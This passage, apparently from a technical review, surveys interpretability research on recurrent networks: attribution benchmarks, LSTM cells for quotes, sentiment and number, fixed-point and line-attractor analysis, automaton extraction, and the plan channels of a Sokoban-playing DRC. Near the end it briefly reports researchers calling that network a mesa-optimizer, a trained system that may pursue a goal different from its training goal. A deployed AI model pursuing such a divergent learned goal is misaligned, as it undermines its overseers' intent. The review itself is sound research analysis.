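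An engineer could also use a model built to estimate the state of each component. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) first fits component health to physical targets, then combines the resulting damage estimates into a forecast. The model has 333 free parameters and 411 readable rules. Its error was 11.5 cycles on N-CMAPSS, a different engine dataset, so this figure can't be compared with the LSTM's.

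### Finding the right time but the wrong sensor

The correct relevances for the 420 cells of an engine window are unknown. Six years earlier, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* had addressed this problem with 70 synthetic datasets, most with 50 features and 50 time steps. The researchers added a constant to the informative cells for one class and subtracted it for the other. Using networks with more than 95% accuracy, they then measured separately how well each method identified the right times and the right features.

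The methods generally found informative time steps but marked almost every feature within them as relevant. For LSTMs, masking the highlighted cells did not have a clearly different effect from masking random ones. If the same holds for engines, a map could correctly show when the readings became important but misidentify the sensor that mattered. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmark generated each feature's background signal independently, while an engine's sensors vary together.

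The benchmark is also a reason to be cautious about the 35 cycles in the deletion test. In most cases, the methods whose top cells caused the steepest fall in accuracy when replaced were among the worst at identifying the informative cells. Unnatural replacement values don't explain this, because the researchers sampled the replacements from the original distribution.

The proposed remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, has two steps. It first masks each whole time step and measures how much the relevance map changes. For time steps with a large change, it then masks each feature and measures the change again. The score for a feature at a given time step is the product of the two changes. In a temporal convolutional network, which has no recurrence, combining the procedure with plain gradients raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative block had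 a fixed position, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the block moved. With 50 time steps and 50 features, the procedure needs to compute up to 2,550 relevance maps to produce one, although a simplified version needs only 100.

### Whether one score per cell is enough

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) raises the more fundamental objection that "flat" methods cannot meet two requirements for global explanations, which summarize a model's behaviour over many inputs. Flat methods score each cell using gradients or by replacing inputs without regard to the others. The first requirement is that an input must score zero if it provides no further information about the forecast once all the other inputs are known, because an early reading may be related to the forecast only through its influence on a later one. The second is that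 two models that agree on all realistic data must receive the same scores.

The argument uses three small models with two readings, $x_1$ and the later $x_2$:

$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma\,(x_2 - \delta x_1)$$

For $f_1$ and $f_2$, the later reading is $\delta x_1$ plus noise. For $f_3$, the later reading is exactly $\delta x_1$, so the bracketed term is always zero and $f_3$ equals $f_1$ on realistic data. By the paper's standard, $x_1$ should score zero for $f_1$ and $f_3$, but not for $f_2$.

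| Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should not be 0) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

TimeSHAP builds on KernelSHAP, a general method. Both alter the input, as do TS-MULE and ShapTime. FIT and WinIT replace readings with samples from a learned model of the data, while Dynamask replaces them with values that follow the series, such as a moving average.

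Integrated Gradients and TimeSHAP do distinguish direct from indirect influence in this example. Since $f_1$ never uses $x_1$, its gradient with respect to $x_1$ is zero, and replacing $x_1$ does not change the output. The paper also presents a theorem that every variant of SHAP gives $x_1$ a nonzero score in such a case, but its own KernelSHAP result of 0.00 contradicts this. The theorem does hold for variants that estimate missing readings from the others, because $x_1$ then helps to estimate $x_2$.

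Both methods fail only on $f_3$, and whether this counts as a failure depends on what the explanation is for. The model does use $x_1$, so the forecast would change if that sensor broke, which an engineer would want to know. A score of zero is correct only if the explanation should describe the model's behaviour on realistic data alone.

The requirement to score zero can also apply to every input the forecast depends on. When $x_2$ is exactly $\delta x_1$, either reading alone determines the forecast. Neither adds any information to the other, so both should score zero by the paper's definition. Engine sensors that carry almost the same information would come close to this case, and an explanation could leave them all out.

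Dynamask passes all three tests with one score per cell, so that format does not by itself make an explanation unfaithful. But it passes only narrowly. The paper counts Dynamask's 0.01 for $f_2$ as a detected influence but counts the same value as an error for TS-MULE on $f_1$. The abstract also attributes the failure to the computation rather than the format, but a later passage calls it "representational" and proposes a larger table, with a score for each combination of input variable, forecast variable and time. For a single forecast such as remaining life, this table has the same shape as an ordinary relevance map. The paper leaves open how to compute scores that meet both of its requirements.

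The examples therefore show that when readings depend on each other, the scores can depend on how a model treats combinations of readings that never occur. They do not establish that single scores per cell are inadequate in general. In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such combinations by training a second network to describe each series with a small set of learned patterns, then changing those patterns instead of masking cells. This is meant to keep the altered series realistic, but the explanation then also depends on how well the second network has learned the data.

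## Cells, trajectories and automata in text models

Relevance scores show which inputs contributed to an output, but not what the network stored in between. For example, a network that closes a quotation 200 characters after the opening mark must have kept some record of that mark. A heatmap of relevance scores can highlight the mark, but it doesn't show where or in what form the network stored the record. Researchers have looked for such records in single memory cells, in the path of the whole hidden state, and in finite tables of states and transitions.

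### Cells that follow quotes, brackets and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs, the largest with three layers of 512 cells, to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or in the source code of the Linux kernel. They then coloured passages of text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell started each line at a high value and fell slowly until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the brackets after an "if" in the code. The training data did not label any of these patterns, but knowing them helps predict the next character. In the novel, for instance, a line break comes about every 70 characters.

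The quote cell stayed on through passages of about 230 characters, although training passed errors back through only 100 steps. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that the cell learned from shorter quotations and then generalized. They also found cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, which they describe as nearly perfect integrators. But a forget gate would have to average 0.997 to keep half of a value for 230 characters, unless the network keeps rewriting the value.

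The network's predictions show that it uses distant characters. The LSTM was much better at predicting line breaks and closing brackets than a model that sees only the last 20 characters. For closing braces in the code, its advantage grew until the opening brace was about 60 characters back and then slowly declined. These results do not show that the cells in the pictures provide the memory.

The pictures are also selected examples. The paper does not report what share of the cells is interpretable, but Karpathy has informally put it at about 5%, which would be about 77 cells in a network of 1,536. Anyone who looks through that many cells will find some that match a familiar pattern on a few pages, and pictures of those pages don't show how often the match fails elsewhere.

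*LSTMVis* (2016) presents a tool for checking such a guess. The user selects a stretch of text, and the tool shows which cells are active there and where else they behave similarly. The test case was an LSTM trained on an artificial language with brackets nested up to four deep. For a selection at the start of the fourth level, the tool found several active cells and other passages at the same level. The network apparently used more than one cell to represent the nesting level.

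### One unit for sentiment

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They then fitted a linear sentiment classifier to the network's final cell state, with a penalty that favours using few units. According to OpenAI's *unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them was highly predictive of sentiment by itself. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

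The small difference shows only that this one unit is nearly sufficient for the task. Radford and colleagues take it to mean that the unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment, but the other 4,095 units could hold much of the same information. Training a classifier on those units alone would test this.

Holding the sentiment unit at 1 while the network generated text produced favourable reviews ("Best hammock ever!"), and holding it at −1 produced complaints. The unit therefore affects the output and does not merely correlate with sentiment. Its control is incomplete, since some negative reviews still contained positive sentences such as "Great little item."

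### What ablation adds

Researchers can test whether a network needs a unit by ablating it, which means holding its activation at zero and measuring what the network can no longer do. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ablated each of the 1,300 units in the Wikipedia language model that Jumelet and colleagues later decomposed, so their result does not depend on picking promising cells by eye.

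The test was again to choose between a singular and a plural verb in sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets". Only two units consistently reduced accuracy to about chance in the harder cases, where the noun between the subject and the verb differed in number from the subject. The table gives accuracies in percent, and a dash means a loss of less than 10%.

| Subject, noun in between | Full network | Without the singular unit | Without the plural unit |
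|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | – | – |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |

These two units store number through their gates: the input gate opens at the subject and then closes, the forget gate stays near 1 across the words between subject and verb, and the output gate opens just before the verb. A separate unit, which tracks whether the network is still processing a phrase between subject and verb, has strong connections to both number units.

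Ablating either unit did little harm when the subject and verb were close together, so the network must also store number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the other units. It worked for several words but began to give the wrong answer around the second noun, because the pattern in those units depended on the most recent noun. Only the two number units kept the subject's number past the second noun. Lakretz and colleagues also suggest that the network defaults to the plural because plural verb forms are more common. This conflicts with the singular default that Jumelet and colleagues found in the biases.

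Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that an ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Other components may also compensate for the missing one, which would hide its importance. For the number units, the behaviour of the gates provides the missing evidence about function. Hu and colleagues add that a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to its importance, and that researchers should treat a single unit as a hypothesis about where to look.

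### Fixed points in one dimension

The hidden state of a network with 500 units is a point in a space with 500 axes, and a text moves it along a path, or trajectory. Elman already plotted such paths for a small recurrent network in 1991, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In 2013, Sussillo and Barak proposed a way to explain the paths of trained networks, starting from fixed points. These are states $h^*$ that the network would keep if its input were zero:

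$$h^* = F(h^*, 0)$$

where $F$ is the network's update from one step to the next. A network with a single unit, $h_t = \tanh(w h_{t-1} + x_t)$, shows what fixed points reveal about memory.

With $w = 0.5$, the only fixed point is 0. The slope of the update there is 0.5, so a small displacement halves at every step and the effect of an input soon fades. With $w = 2$, the fixed points are 0, 0.96 and −0.96. The slope at 0 is 2, so nearby states move away from it. The slope at the other two is only 0.17, so nearby states quickly return to them. This unit can store the sign of a strong input indefinitely, but not its size. If we remove the tanh and set $w = 1$, every value is a fixed point, so the unit can hold any number. This is the constant error carrousel from which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built the LSTM.

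Linearisation replaces the update near a fixed point with a straight line:

$$h_t - h^* \approx \lambda\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + b\,x_t$$

Here $\lambda$ is the slope with respect to the previous state and $b$ the slope with respect to the input. For the unit with $w = 2$, a state 0.05 below the upper fixed point moves to 0.949 under the linear approximation and to 0.948 under the exact update. After $k$ further steps, an input contributes $\lambda^k b x$. Its effect falls to 37% of its initial size after $1/|\ln\lambda|$ steps, the time constant. This is 1.4 steps for $\lambda = 0.5$, about 100 for 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999.

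In a larger network, the Jacobian matrix replaces $\lambda$. Its eigenvectors give directions, called modes, that evolve independently in the linear approximation, each with its own eigenvalue and time constant.

### A line that adds up sentiment

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied this analysis to four recurrent architectures, including the LSTM, each trained to tell positive from negative reviews on three datasets. In the main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state, far fewer than before training.

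To find fixed points, they started from states the network had visited while reading reviews and adjusted each one until an update with zero input hardly changed it. The roughly 500 points they found lay along a curve running in the direction that the output layer uses to decide between positive and negative. States near the curve moved onto it and then almost stopped. A curve with this property is called a line attractor.

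In the linear approximation, a word $x_t$ read $k$ steps before the end changes the final state by

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \,\big(\ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}} x_t\big)$$

The term in brackets is how strongly the word drives mode $a$, $r_a$ is the direction in which it moves the state, and $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction that remains. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words and pointed along the curve. The next two had time constants of about 100 words, and the rest faded faster. Over the length of an average Yelp review, about 175 words, the slowest mode keeps about 84% of a word's effect, and a mode with a time constant of 100 keeps 17%.

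Positive words pushed the state towards one end of the line, negative words towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. The position on the line is therefore close to a running total of the evidence. This would help explain why the logistic regression of Murdoch and colleagues, which also adds up the evidence from individual words, did nearly as well as their LSTM on film reviews.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found similar results for all the architectures and datasets. They also compared the linear approximation with the full network at each step and found small errors, though these can accumulate over a long review.

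A running total alone cannot explain how context changes a word's effect. In the linear approximation, "good" pushes the state in the same direction with or without "not" in front of it. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studies this problem with a gated network trained on an artificial task, in which "extremely" strengthens the effect of the next word and "not" reverses the effect of words in the next four steps. The trained network again had a line attractor, which held the running total. It held the temporary context in other directions, through faster modes associated with the fading effects of "extremely" and "not".

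### Seven intents and a few fixed points

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, studied networks that sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. Earlier work on text classification had predicted that the hidden state would vary in one dimension fewer than the number of classes, which means a line for two classes and six dimensions for seven. With 20 hidden units, the hidden state needed five dimensions in an LSTM and four in a GRU or a simple RNN.

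Each request moved the state outward from its starting point, and the final states formed a separate cluster for each intent. The output layer has one weight vector per intent, and these vectors pointed in nearly the same directions as the cluster centres, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.96 (1 means the same direction).

The fixed points fit this picture less well. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues suggest that attractors can serve as the centres of the intent regions, but the networks had only three to five stable fixed points for seven intents. The other fixed points were saddle points, which attract the state in some directions and repel it in others. Requests are short, so the state may not settle before the network has to answer. The fixed-point counts are only for GRUs and simple RNNs, and the analysis does not cover how individual words deflect the state.

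The second dataset, of questions about air travel, reveals more about failures. Almost 74% of the questions have the same intent, asking about flights. A GRU reached 93.7% accuracy overall but failed on many rare intents. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues measured two conditions for success. The final states of an intent should be separate from those of other intents, and the output vector should point at them. A separation score near 1 means a distinct cluster, and a negative score means the states lie closer to another intent's cluster.

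| Intent | Test questions | F1 | Separation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Quantity | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Flight number | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Meal | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

The network grouped questions about flight numbers well, but the output vector pointed in a different direction. Questions about meals met neither condition. The distinction is useful because the first problem might be fixed in the output layer alone, while the second lies in the recurrent part. But the rare intents have only a few test questions each, and the two conditions do not explain every case. Questions about quantities met both and still had an F1 of 0.55, because the network also assigned other questions to that class.

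### From hidden states to a finite-state machine

A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for every state and input symbol. It accepts a sequence if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. For example, a machine can recognize strings of "a" and "b" that never contain "aa" with three states, because it only has to track whether the last letter was an "a" and whether "aa" has already occurred. If an RNN behaves like such a machine, we can write down everything it does in a small table.

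In 1996, Omlin and Giles described a way to extract the transition table. Their method divides each hidden unit's range into equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden states into boxes, and treats each box as one state. Starting from the network's initial state, it feeds in each possible symbol, records which box that symbol leads to, and repeats this from each new box. It uses one hidden state from each box to determine all the transitions out of that box.

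With two intervals per unit, a network of eight units has 256 boxes, but one with 100 units has about $10^{30}$. Later researchers therefore grouped the states that the network visits, for example with k-means clustering. Both methods fix the division in advance. If two states that lead to different outcomes fall into the same group, the automaton will be wrong, and neither method has a step for detecting the error.

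### Queries and counterexamples

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a recurrent network as the teacher for L\*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from the teacher's answers to two kinds of queries, whether a given string belongs to the language and whether the current automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a string that it misclassifies.

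For example, a network might reject every string containing "aa". It accepts the empty string, "a" and "b", so L\* first proposes a one-state machine that accepts everything. If the teacher returns "aa" as a counterexample, L\* can infer that the empty string and "a" must lead to different states, because adding "a" to the first gives an accepted string and adding it to the second gives a rejected one. With further questions, it arrives at the three-state machine.

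Running a network on a string shows whether it accepts that string. Checking whether a whole automaton matches the network is generally intractable, as *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) also notes when it extends the approach to Transformers. Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the proposed automaton with a second, rough one built by dividing the network's hidden states into groups. When the two disagree on a string, they run the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L\* receives the string as a counterexample. If the rough one was wrong, they split one of its groups in two and restart the comparison.

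This removes the need to choose the number of groups in advance. Every counterexample is a string on which the network and the automaton differ, and every state in the extracted automaton is needed to explain some behaviour of the network. The extraction also produced strings that some networks misclassified even though they had classified all their training and test strings correctly, so these networks had not learned the intended language.

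The final automaton is still not guaranteed to match the network, since the two automata can agree and both be wrong. For some networks the process also takes very long and produces more than 30,000 states. Weiss and colleagues then stop at a time or size limit and use the last automaton that L\* proposed. They report that these automata still generalize well to the networks, but one with tens of thousands of states is too large for a person to read.

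### When extraction fails

The fidelity of an extracted automaton is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network. In *A Global Post hoc XAI Method for Interpreting LSTM* (December 2024), Gupta, Qureshi and Longo measured it for the clustering approach, though on time series instead of text. They converted daily curves of electricity demand in Italy into sequences of three, five or seven symbols and trained LSTMs to tell the colder months from the warmer ones. The best LSTMs reached 96.4% accuracy. Clustering the hidden states gave automata with fidelity between 0.48 and 0.59.

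The best automaton matched the LSTM on about 96 of 164 sequences. The abstract describes this as high fidelity, but with two classes, random guessing would match the network half the time. Fidelity on new data could be even lower, because Gupta and colleagues also used these validation sequences to build the automata. Even if a diagram of such an automaton is easy to follow, it does not explain the LSTM.

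Extracting an automaton is difficult by any method when the network's behaviour needs more states than a table can hold. Brackets nested up to four levels need only a few states, but each additional level needs another one. A network that counts brackets in a memory cell can handle depths that a given automaton cannot. A large vocabulary is also an obstacle, because the automaton needs a transition for every symbol in every state. The language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied has a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

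The line attractor presents a different problem because its states have no natural boundaries. Suppose we cut a line from −1 to 1 into ten segments, and a mildly positive word moves the state by 0.05. If the sample that determines a segment's transitions lies at its lower end, the automaton stays in that segment however often the word is repeated. In the network, four such words would move the state by a whole segment. More segments reduce the error but enlarge the transition table. Networks built around discrete states avoid this problem, but for a trained sentiment classifier, a position on a line is a shorter and more accurate description than a list of states.

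## The plan inside a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have found single cells in text models that track quotation marks or sentiment, but tracking these is a small part of what the models do. Researchers have traced much more of the computation in a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in the wrong corner stays there and makes the puzzle unsolvable. The standard puzzles have four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge.

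Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network for such puzzles, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, which makes moves that lead to higher reward more likely and gives the network no simulator of the game or search procedure. They wanted to know whether such a network would learn to plan anyway.

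### Three layers, run three times per move

The best-studied version, DRC(3,3), has three convolutional LSTM layers and runs all three in sequence three times before each move. Each pass through the layers is called a tick. A convolutional LSTM follows the LSTM equations but replaces the large weight matrices with kernels, small tables of 3 × 3 weights. A kernel computes a square's new value from the old values on that square and its eight neighbours, and the network uses the same kernel everywhere on the grid. Unlike the usual LSTM output gate, the one in this network uses tanh, so it can be negative.

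The hidden state of each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the puzzle. In a DRC, the number at row 3, column 5 usually concerns that square or one close by, so researchers can lay a channel over the puzzle and compare the two. They can't do this with an ordinary LSTM, where a number's position in the hidden state doesn't indicate what it represents. The grid also helps the network play. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the test puzzles, while a version with ordinary LSTM layers solved 74%.

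### Extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues first looked for planning in the network's behaviour. They made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a puzzle, which let the recurrent layers keep running on an unchanged picture. DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty puzzles, but a simpler LSTM did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, and found a similar gain. Six extra steps raised its solve rate on medium puzzles from 76.6% to 81.3%. In the puzzles it solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

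The network also delays without being forced to. It sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, standing still replaced many of the circles. Training therefore seems to have favoured delaying because it gives the network time to compute.

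### Probes that predict and change moves

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for a plan inside the network, because behaviour alone can't show whether it stores one. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, or "never" if that wouldn't happen. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square.

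Each probe received only the 32 cell-state values at one square in one layer, yet the probes far outperformed similar probes that received the puzzle picture. Adding the neighbouring squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores information about a future move at the square where the move will happen.

The predictions, drawn as arrows, form routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate over 15 extra ticks. In selected examples, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one. Bush and colleagues compared this to bidirectional search, though their evidence was a set of pictures.

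Their evidence that the plan affects behaviour is stronger. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which a box could be pushed along a short or a long route. They added the probes' weight vectors to the cell state to favour the long route. Doing this in the third layer made the network solve the puzzle by the long route in 98.8% of the player puzzles and 80.6% of the box puzzles. Random vectors of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

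Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, on positions from standard puzzles. The table gives each probe's F1 score and how often changing its prediction changed the network's move accordingly, in percent. The last column counts a success if at least one alternative direction worked without obviously trapping a box.

| Probe | F1 | Move changed, average | Move changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
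| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

A probe can predict the next box from the network's activations quite well, but editing the activations along that probe's direction has little effect. A probe can find information that the network does not use, or does not use in that form. The box directions are the best candidate for the plan, and a probe could predict them about 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

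### Reading the channels directly

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, went on to inspect all 96 channels of the same network by eye. They found that many are readable without a probe. For example, one channel is strongly active on the squares from which the player will push a box down. (In some channels the sign is reversed, or the pattern sits a square or two away from its place in the puzzle.)

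They checked the labels by editing channels in 10,000 positions and counting how often this changed the move to one of the intended kind. The last column gives this percentage for the groups they tested.

| What the channels mark | Channels | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|
| Future box moves in one direction | 20 | 86.3 |
| Future player moves in one direction | 10 | 53.2 |
| Future moves in several directions | 29 | – |
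| Next move, at the player's square | 4 | 98.9 |
| Next move, on every square | 4 | 99.7 |
| Targets, and sometimes boxes or the player | 8 | – |
| No label | 21 | – |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, which hold the plan. Editing the box and player channels together scored 88.1%. Editing the player channels alone scored lower because they matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test included pushes.

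Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that channels are better than probes for controlling the network, because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The player scores support this, with 53.2% for channels and 20.7% for probes. The box scores, 86.3% and 82.5%, offer little support because their margins of error overlap.

Some path channels hold moves for the next ten steps or so, and others hold moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over, and then the second push is transferred to a short-term channel.

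The network turns this plan into a move by copying box moves into the player channels, shifted by one square because the player has to stand above a box to push it down. Four other channels pick out the move at the player's square, and another four spread it over the whole grid, where the output layer reads it.

### Building a path on a small grid

In this simplified example of how the path channels fill up, a box stands at A1 and its target is C3, with open floor all around so that the player can get behind the box. An arrow on a square means that the channel for that direction is active there.

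| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | box ↓ → | → | ↓ |
| 2 | ↓ | | ↓ |
| 3 | → | → | target |

The network's first layers, which process the picture, place arrows only next to the ends of the route. They mark "down" and "right" at the box. They also mark "right" at B3 and "down" at C2, since a push from either of those two squares would put the box on the target.

Plan extension kernels then lengthen these pieces. The forward kernel for "down" copies activation one square down, from A1 to A2, because a box pushed down from A1 arrives at A2 and can continue. The backward kernel for "right" copies activation one square left, from B3 to A3, because a box moving right into B3 must come from A3. The same steps add "right" at B1 and "down" at C1, which completes both routes. In larger puzzles, where the pieces may not line up, weaker kernels add turns. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*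 (2026), the revised version of the paper, describes these kernels as part of a learned transition model (a model of how actions change the game) because they encode where each push takes a box.

The box can take only one route, so "down" and "right" compete at A1. Each short-term channel strengthens itself and weakens the channels for other directions. Suppose each update doubles a channel's value and subtracts the other channel's. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, the values become 0.7 and 0.4, then 1.0 and 0.1, so a small initial lead decides the route.

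Now suppose A3 is a wall. The network puts a negative value there in the "down" channel, and the backward kernel copies it up to A2 and A1, just as it would copy a positive one. If this lowers "down" at A1 from 0.6 to 0.3, the next update gives 0.1 for "down" and 0.7 for "right", so the network selects the route along the top. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to backtracking in a conventional search program, which abandons a dead end and returns to an earlier choice. But the network never lists complete plans, and it works out a path for each box separately.

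### Tests of the mechanism

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing what they have accumulated should do the most damage. At each step, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a group's activations with those the network would compute from the previous picture alone, starting from an empty state. This removed older information but kept what the channels could compute within one step. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, and doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the first group is larger, they also tested random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. Most of the difference therefore comes from what the channels store rather than the size of the group, although the other 37 evidently store something useful too.

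A similar test replaced parts of the LSTM with their average values at the start of every step. Replacing the cell state lowered the solve rate by only 21%, and replacing the forget gate lowered it by less than 3%. When the hidden state was replaced, the network solved no puzzles. Although the original LSTM was designed around its protected memory cell, this network stores its plan mostly in the hidden state and rewrites it at every tick.

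Further experiments each changed one part of the mechanism. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, removing the kernels connecting "down" and "right" left both routes active. To test backtracking, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at walls positive. In one large puzzle, the network then planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 puzzles, the same change stopped a neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the competition between directions, which also produces negative values in short-term channels.

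Another experiment tested how the network chooses between routes by starting it with two partly drawn ones, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. It apparently chooses whichever route connects first and most strongly. Short routes normally connect first, so this is usually consistent with the training reward, which penalizes every step.

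Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random seeds. An automatic procedure found 28 to 36 box and player channels in each, including short-term and long-term ones. All four had similar extension kernels, and most showed the competition between directions. This supports the mechanism for this architecture and game, but the comparison covers only channel labels and averaged kernels. Averaging can hide irregularities in individual kernels. In the original network, most of the individual kernels linking "down" channels do not show the ideal pattern.

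### Repairing the plan on larger puzzles

The network's kernels work on a grid of any size, but its output layer accepts only 10 × 10 grids. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer with a small probe, and the network solved some puzzles with three to four times the area of its training puzzles. But it failed in a simple zigzag corridor on every grid larger than 15 × 15, no matter how long it had to compute.

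Activation in the path channels weakens as a path grows, so the plan stops after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by a constant counteracts the weakening. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the puzzle used to study backtracking.

The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 puzzle as 1.4. The more detailed appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably correct. Either way, the repair followed from the explanation of the channels, and a merely plausible explanation would be unlikely to lead to one. The repair has limits, since even the strengthened plan fades on much larger puzzles.

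### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial. They left 21 channels unlabeled, and they cannot explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. They also tested parts of the mechanism separately, so they have no measure like the fidelity of an extracted automaton to show how well the described algorithm would play by itself. Size is only part of the difficulty, since some networks with a few hundred parameters are also hard to explain fully.

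The labels depend largely on manual inspection, and some are imprecise. To check them, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations from the positions of objects and the future moves. The average correlation was 0.66 for the box channels but only 0.48 for the 29 channels that combine directions, close to the 0.40 for unlabeled channels. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because a linear prediction doesn't capture rejected routes or gradual changes. Still, the combined channels make up almost half of the path channels, and their role is much less clear than that of the box channels.

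The researchers have also changed their view of whether the network searches. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value, because they had found no representation of such values. They now treat the strength of a path's activation as a kind of value, and in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. In AI safety research, this means a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal, which may differ from the training goal. The experiments do show the network selecting between competing routes. But its choice of the 13-square route shows that activation strength does not track the reward a route would earn, so it is a value only in a loose sense.

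### Follow-up work in 2026

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) applied the probes of Bush and colleagues to other convolutional LSTMs trained on Sokoban, which run their layers only once per move. At first, a four-layer network's activations revealed more of the player's future path than a two-layer network's. The two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and the two networks performed almost equally well. This fits the idea that a recurrent network can keep building a plan from one move to the next.

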